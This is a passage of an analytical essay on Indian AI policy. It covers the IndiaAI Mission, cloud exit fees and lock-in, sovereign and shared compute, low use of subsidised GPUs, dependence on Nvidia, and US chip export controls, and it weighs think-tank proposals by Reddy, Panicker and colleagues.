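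The other caution is about the motives of large companies, which strengthen their position when developers build on LLaMA or on Google's and Meta's free tools for making AI models. A Google researcher wrote in a leaked memo that "owning the ecosystem" was extremely valuable, as Google had found with Chrome and Android. Grants to independent projects could reduce dependence on these companies, but a grant to a project that Meta already pays for might only save Meta money.

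The Indian government has followed the advice on funding only in part. None of the IndiaAI Mission's seven pillars is a fund for maintaining open-source projects, and the models it funds are Indian. By July 2026 the government had picked 20 "indigenous" proposals to support, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That November it also used the word for Chariot-1, a set of models that an Indian company developed under the Mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). An indigenous model can be at any of Solaiman's six levels, so the label does not show whether other developers can build on the model.

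One official programme does promote open-source AI, with Meta as a partner. According to the Press Information Bureau, IndiaAI and Meta set up a generative AI centre at IIT Jodhpur, another engineering institute, and launched YuvAi, a programme for 100,000 students and young developers over three years. Participants should learn useful skills, but if they learn them on Meta's models, they will have a reason to keep using those models. Panicker and his co-authors warned about this kind of influence.

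## Computing power, chip access and wider use of AI

AI developers need computing hardware as well as data. They can buy the hardware, which is expensive, or rent it from a cloud provider, and most Indian AI companies rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In the Pathway paper, Reddy and colleagues want Indian AI companies to have full access to the most advanced equipment. They also want India to depend less on foreign suppliers, which conflicts with the first aim because the most advanced equipment is foreign.

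### Rules for cloud providers

The authors recommend regulating cloud providers lightly while governments are still learning what AI can do. An industry-led body would write and enforce codes of conduct, best practices and technical standards, an idea they take from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India. The codes should encourage competition and help different companies' systems work together. Providers would still have to obey data protection and security rules.

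Panicker's proposals on cloud computing are mainly meant to prevent lock-in, where a customer stays with a provider because leaving costs too much. Cloud companies offer AI developers deep discounts at the start. They usually charge nothing to move data in, but they do charge to move it out.

Suppose a startup in Pune keeps 200 terabytes of medical scans with one provider and could save ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) a month by switching to a rival. If the exit fee is ₹7 per gigabyte, moving the scans would cost ₹14 lakh, which the startup would take 14 months to recover. An ordinary office with one terabyte of files would pay ₹7,000. Exit fees therefore cost AI companies the most, because they hold far more data than most customers. The fees also discourage a company from storing data with one provider and training models on another's cheaper chips, since it would pay again whenever it moved a new batch.

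An industry-led body may be the wrong one to address exit fees, because its largest members would probably be the companies that collect them. Reddy and colleagues themselves worry about regulatory capture. They do not propose a cap on the fees or say what would happen to a provider that ignored the code. Technical standards would help customers whose software runs on only one cloud, but a startup whose software was already portable would still face the ₹14 lakh bill.

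The authors are much tougher on foreign providers when the Indian government deals with them directly. They think India can use the size of its market to negotiate over data localisation (keeping data on servers inside the country), taxes, dispute settlement and liability. A common legal framework would cover cross-border data and conflicts between countries' laws.

The light touch and the hard bargaining are partly compatible. A government can leave pricing and technical standards largely to the industry and still insist that an Indian hospital be able to sue its cloud provider in an Indian court. Localisation is harder to reconcile with a light touch because it is a binding duty. It may require a company to build data centres, which Amazon can afford more easily than a small foreign rival can, so it could reduce the competition the authors want. It would also partly reverse the 2023 data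 protection Act, which relaxed the localisation rules.

India's bargaining position is also weaker than the size of its market suggests. If talks with Microsoft broke down and the government restricted the company's cloud, the Indian startups that run on it would suffer first. The government might do better to bargain for lower exit fees, which would help those startups directly. The proposed legal framework includes data portability among its principles, but exit fees are not on the proposed list of things to negotiate.

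### State-owned compute

Relying on foreign clouds carries some risks that bargaining cannot remove. A foreign government could order a provider to hand over Indian data, and a disaster, an attack or a shortage of chips could interrupt the service. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend sovereign computing resources for the military, government, industry and universities.

The case is strongest for the military, which cannot sensibly run secret systems on a foreign company's servers. Startups want cheap, fast machines and easy access, while a military facility has to keep most people out. In a crisis the armed forces would presumably take priority, and a startup that depended on the shared machines could lose its service when it had no alternative. The authors do not discuss how to divide the capacity. They also seem unsure about the civilian half of the proposal, because they ask in their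 closing questions whether there is a valid argument for a domestic AI cloud for industry and academia.

The authors consider a public supercomputer as an interim measure. The government would buy a large number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and startups would rent time on them. The authors doubt how long it would stay useful. Nvidia's H100 chip was scarce when they wrote, and a faster generation was coming. A startup that needs 60 days to train its model on the public machine will struggle against a competitor that needs 30 on newer chips, even if the public machine is cheaper.

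Buying chips also leaves India dependent on the company that makes them. The authors put Nvidia's share of the market for business and data-centre GPUs at 91.4%. They attribute this largely to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which universities have taught since 2007 and which is hard to transfer to other hardware. Translation software can run CUDA programs on AMD or Intel chips, but Nvidia's licence prohibits it. A government that moved its work from Microsoft's cloud to its own Nvidia cluster would still depend on an American supplier.

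The authors suggest that India use its many chip designers to build a software layer that lets AI programs run on different makers' chips. They admit that this needs further study, and Nvidia's rivals have had strong reasons to attempt something similar for years. The authors' other suggestion, to make chips for running finished models, looks more practical. Those chips can use older manufacturing processes and open designs, and by the authors' figures, training accounts for only about 20% of demand for AI chips. India could therefore make some of the chips its companies need without matching Nvidia's best.

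### The compute conundrum

How much compute India needs depends on what it wants to build. Reddy and colleagues describe a "compute conundrum" in which a country can either maximise its capacity to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or use a smaller capacity well for particular problems. Mohanty and Ranjan (2024) had already used the phrase that February in *India's Compute Conundrum*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India. Mohanty also took part in the roundtable on the Pathway paper.

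For now, the authors prefer small models trained on relevant data for farming, health or education, with a "more targeted and modest" domestic capacity. They support this with estimates that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and costs $700,000 a day to run. At that rate, the running costs exceed the training cost after about 143 days. Training one such model, which its developer would soon replace, and running it for a year would cost roughly $355 million, two-thirds of the $533 million that the IndiaAI Mission set aside for compute.

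Small models still partly depend on large ones. Developers often make a small model by training it on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, or by adapting a larger model that someone else has released. An Indian crop-advice model may be cheap because a company abroad paid to train the larger model behind it. If that company stops releasing its models, the next version could cost much more or fall behind.

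The authors accept that countries may need larger models and far more compute if AGI appears to offer clear geopolitical advantages. That condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2024, since the British tests of hacking ability show that general-purpose models now matter for national security. This strengthens the argument for wanting a larger model but doesn't make one affordable, so the authors' preference still seems reasonable for most of India's spending.

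Their more useful warning is that India had no reliable figure for the compute it already had and no accurate estimate of what it would soon need. Without both numbers, a government cannot tell whether it lacks chips or customers for them, and it could easily spend money on the wrong problem. They also want any new capacity to be easy to expand or redirect, open to cooperation with friendly countries, and planned with its electricity use in mind.

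### Open Cloud Compute and the lesson of UPI

Connecting existing machines is one way to get more from them. In May 2024 People+ai, part of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, launched Open Cloud Compute, a project to create a shared marketplace of small data centres. Customers could choose among the centres by processing power, speed of response and distance. The project had 24 partners, including Indian startups, AMD, Oracle and Dell.

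Reddy and colleagues like the idea, although they would still want state-owned machines for military and government work. Small providers could together offer what only a very large company offers now, and customers could leave one provider without leaving the network. The network might also be a cheaper way to build domestic capacity than starting from nothing.

They also expect the network to be more secure, but this is less certain. A fire at one data centre would interrupt less of the service if the work could move to another. But a hospital would have to trust an operator it may never have heard of with its records, and small operators can rarely afford security staff like Google's.

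Training a large model requires many chips to work together for long periods, with very fast connections between them, so the marketplace's scattered data centres are poorly suited to it. They could handle small models and the everyday running of finished ones. Open Cloud Compute therefore makes most sense if India prioritises that work over training large models.

The authors' main worry comes from the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments between banks. Many companies offer UPI apps, but the National Payments Corporation of India alone runs the underlying system. It has set limits on how many transactions an outside app may handle, so that no single app becomes dominant. The authors consider these limits misguided and say they distort the market, and they point out that Google Pay and PhonePe dominate UPI anyway.

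Open Cloud Compute could have both problems, with an operator that interferes too much and a few large providers that win most of the business. The authors do not resolve the tension between these fears. If limits on large providers are misguided, the operator needs another way to prevent dominance, such as letting customers move their data elsewhere without a fee. Cloud computing may need such a rule more than payments do, because changing a payment app takes a few minutes, while the Pune startup would have to move 200 terabytes to switch providers. The authors were also unsure who would maintain the network, how it would set prices and whether Amazon and Google could join.

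### The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs

The government has built up its supply of GPUs much faster than it first planned. In May 2024, Carnegie India described a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, with about ₹4,568 crore for compute, partnerships with private companies and subsidies for priority sectors. By October 2025, the Press Information Bureau counted 38,000 GPUs, and the subsidised price was roughly ₹65 per GPU per hour.

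At that price, a startup that uses 1,000 GPUs for 30 days needs 720,000 GPU-hours and pays ₹4.68 crore (₹46.8 million). This is a large sum for a new company but far less than the cost of a model like GPT-4, so the scheme fits the specialised models that Panicker and his co-authors favour. The Mission also offers a full subsidy for training foundation models. This can get a promising project started, but a developer who pays nothing has little reason to ask whether the model is worth the cost of the computing.

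In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* reported that the Mission's portal offered about 40,000 GPUs, of which 15,114, or 38%, were in use. The portal had just over 300 users, who were each using about 50 GPUs on average. The ministry nevertheless wanted another 25,000, mostly Nvidia's newer B200 chips. If use had stayed the same, adding them would have lowered the share in use to 23%.

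The Takshashila post suggests that bureaucratic hurdles may be the cause. For example, a startup needs official recognition and proof of experience in AI before it can use the portal. Demand may also be lower than the government assumed, or companies may prefer to pay more for a cloud they already know. These explanations call for different remedies, and more chips would not help with any of them. The Pathway paper warned about this kind of mistake when it noted that figures on capacity and demand were missing.

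Ten days after the Takshashila post described the portal as "heavily underutilised", Goswami and colleagues at the same institution graded the prediction of underuse as wrong. The post's figures suggest the prediction was closer to right.

Panicker criticises the scheme's design more directly in *India's AI compute conundrum*, an article written with Reddy for The Hindu newspaper. Panicker and Reddy accept that the ministry's decision to let companies apply at any time to join its list of approved compute providers may seem helpful in the short term. But they argue that the process interferes with the market and creates paperwork for both providers and users. They also argue that the supply of compute will last only if companies are free to offer what customers want. The portal's low use is consistent with their argument, though it cannot show how much of the problem comes from the approval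 process.

In *Strengthening the IndiaAI mission*, published in the Deccan Herald, Reddy and Panicker want the government to fund AI in ways that let the market judge which projects have value. One example would be a voucher that startups could spend with any cloud provider. Startups could choose their own machines, and the government would learn which ones they wanted. But most of the money might go to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would do little for strategic autonomy.

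Because the government relies on private suppliers, the companies that own the chips bear much of the loss as the chips age. Taxpayers would bear that loss if the state owned a supercomputer. But relying on suppliers also gives the government less control, since approved companies have their own customers and are not a substitute for machines that the military can command.

S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, judges the Mission by a different standard. He told Choudhury and Tripathi, in *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, that it was meant as a catalyst to focus attention on what AI in India needs, and that it had succeeded in this. Drawing attention is easier than increasing use. Krishnan also said that any Indian foundation model must compete globally to succeed, which is more ambitious than building the small models in the Pathway paper and would require much more compute.

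### American controls on chips

India's plans for computing power also depend on US government decisions. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 but was withdrawn, would have given the United States and 18 allies, including Britain and Japan, unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some models. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have had no access. India, in the middle group, would have faced limits on how many chips it could import.

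Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the rule's purposes as control over advanced technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals with individual countries. In their Takshashila Institution post that month, Panicker and his co-authors repeat an objection by one of them, Pranay Kotasthane, that a government needs a separate policy for each goal. For instance, a limit strict enough to keep chips from China will also reduce American companies' sales in India.

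The authors concede that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for several years, because the rule's limits were far above Indian demand. They were more concerned about where companies would invest. Many multinationals do engineering work in Indian offices known as global capability centres. A company that might one day need American permission to equip its Bengaluru office could decide to expand in Tokyo instead, and skilled people would then follow the investment. This is plausible, but the authors give no estimate of how many projects would have moved.

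They conclude that Indian companies can now buy the chips they need, so the government should reconsider its emphasis on buying GPUs and could turn to other priorities. Their evidence supports only part of this. If the limits were never going to restrict India's purchases, repealing them did not change how many chips India could get, and the case for government purchases was about as weak before May 2025 as after it. The Pathway paper had already given a stronger reason to reconsider government purchases by showing that a country that stockpiles Nvidia's chips still depends on Nvidia.

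The repeal also gave India no lasting assurance. The post describes an era of export controls, and Prasad, Reddy and Panicker, in *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, expected controls on AI to persist in other forms. The Chip Security Act, a proposal in Congress, would require advanced chips to transmit their location. Panicker and his co-authors oppose it because it would add cost and allow surveillance even in friendly countries. A chip owned by an Indian ministry could still send its location to a foreign manufacturer. This is a reason to develop some Indian chips for military work, and Panicker and his co-authors want India to have a baseline capability. They doubt that India can build it quickly, because the country relies heavily on foreign software and machinery.

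They are also sceptical that controls can hold back China for long. Malaysia's imports of AI chips and related equipment rose steeply after the restrictions began, and Chinese companies were reportedly the main customers of the data centres there. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a fraction of the compute that OpenAI used for its leading models. But judging by the post's own figures, controls still seem to put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip performs 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell, so a Chinese developer might need six to eight Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia.

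The authors wrote that the newest models were not a drastic improvement on earlier ones, and that the compute for running models, which needs less advanced chips, now mattered more than the compute for training. Models have since improved sharply, as the British hacking tests show, which weakens this part of the argument. The authors want an international consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure instead of controls by one country. Developers who want to be trusted might cooperate, but the companies that evaded the chip restrictions probably would not.

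The post does not specify which other priorities the Indian government should turn to. Reddy and Panicker's "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion" followed in September 2026.
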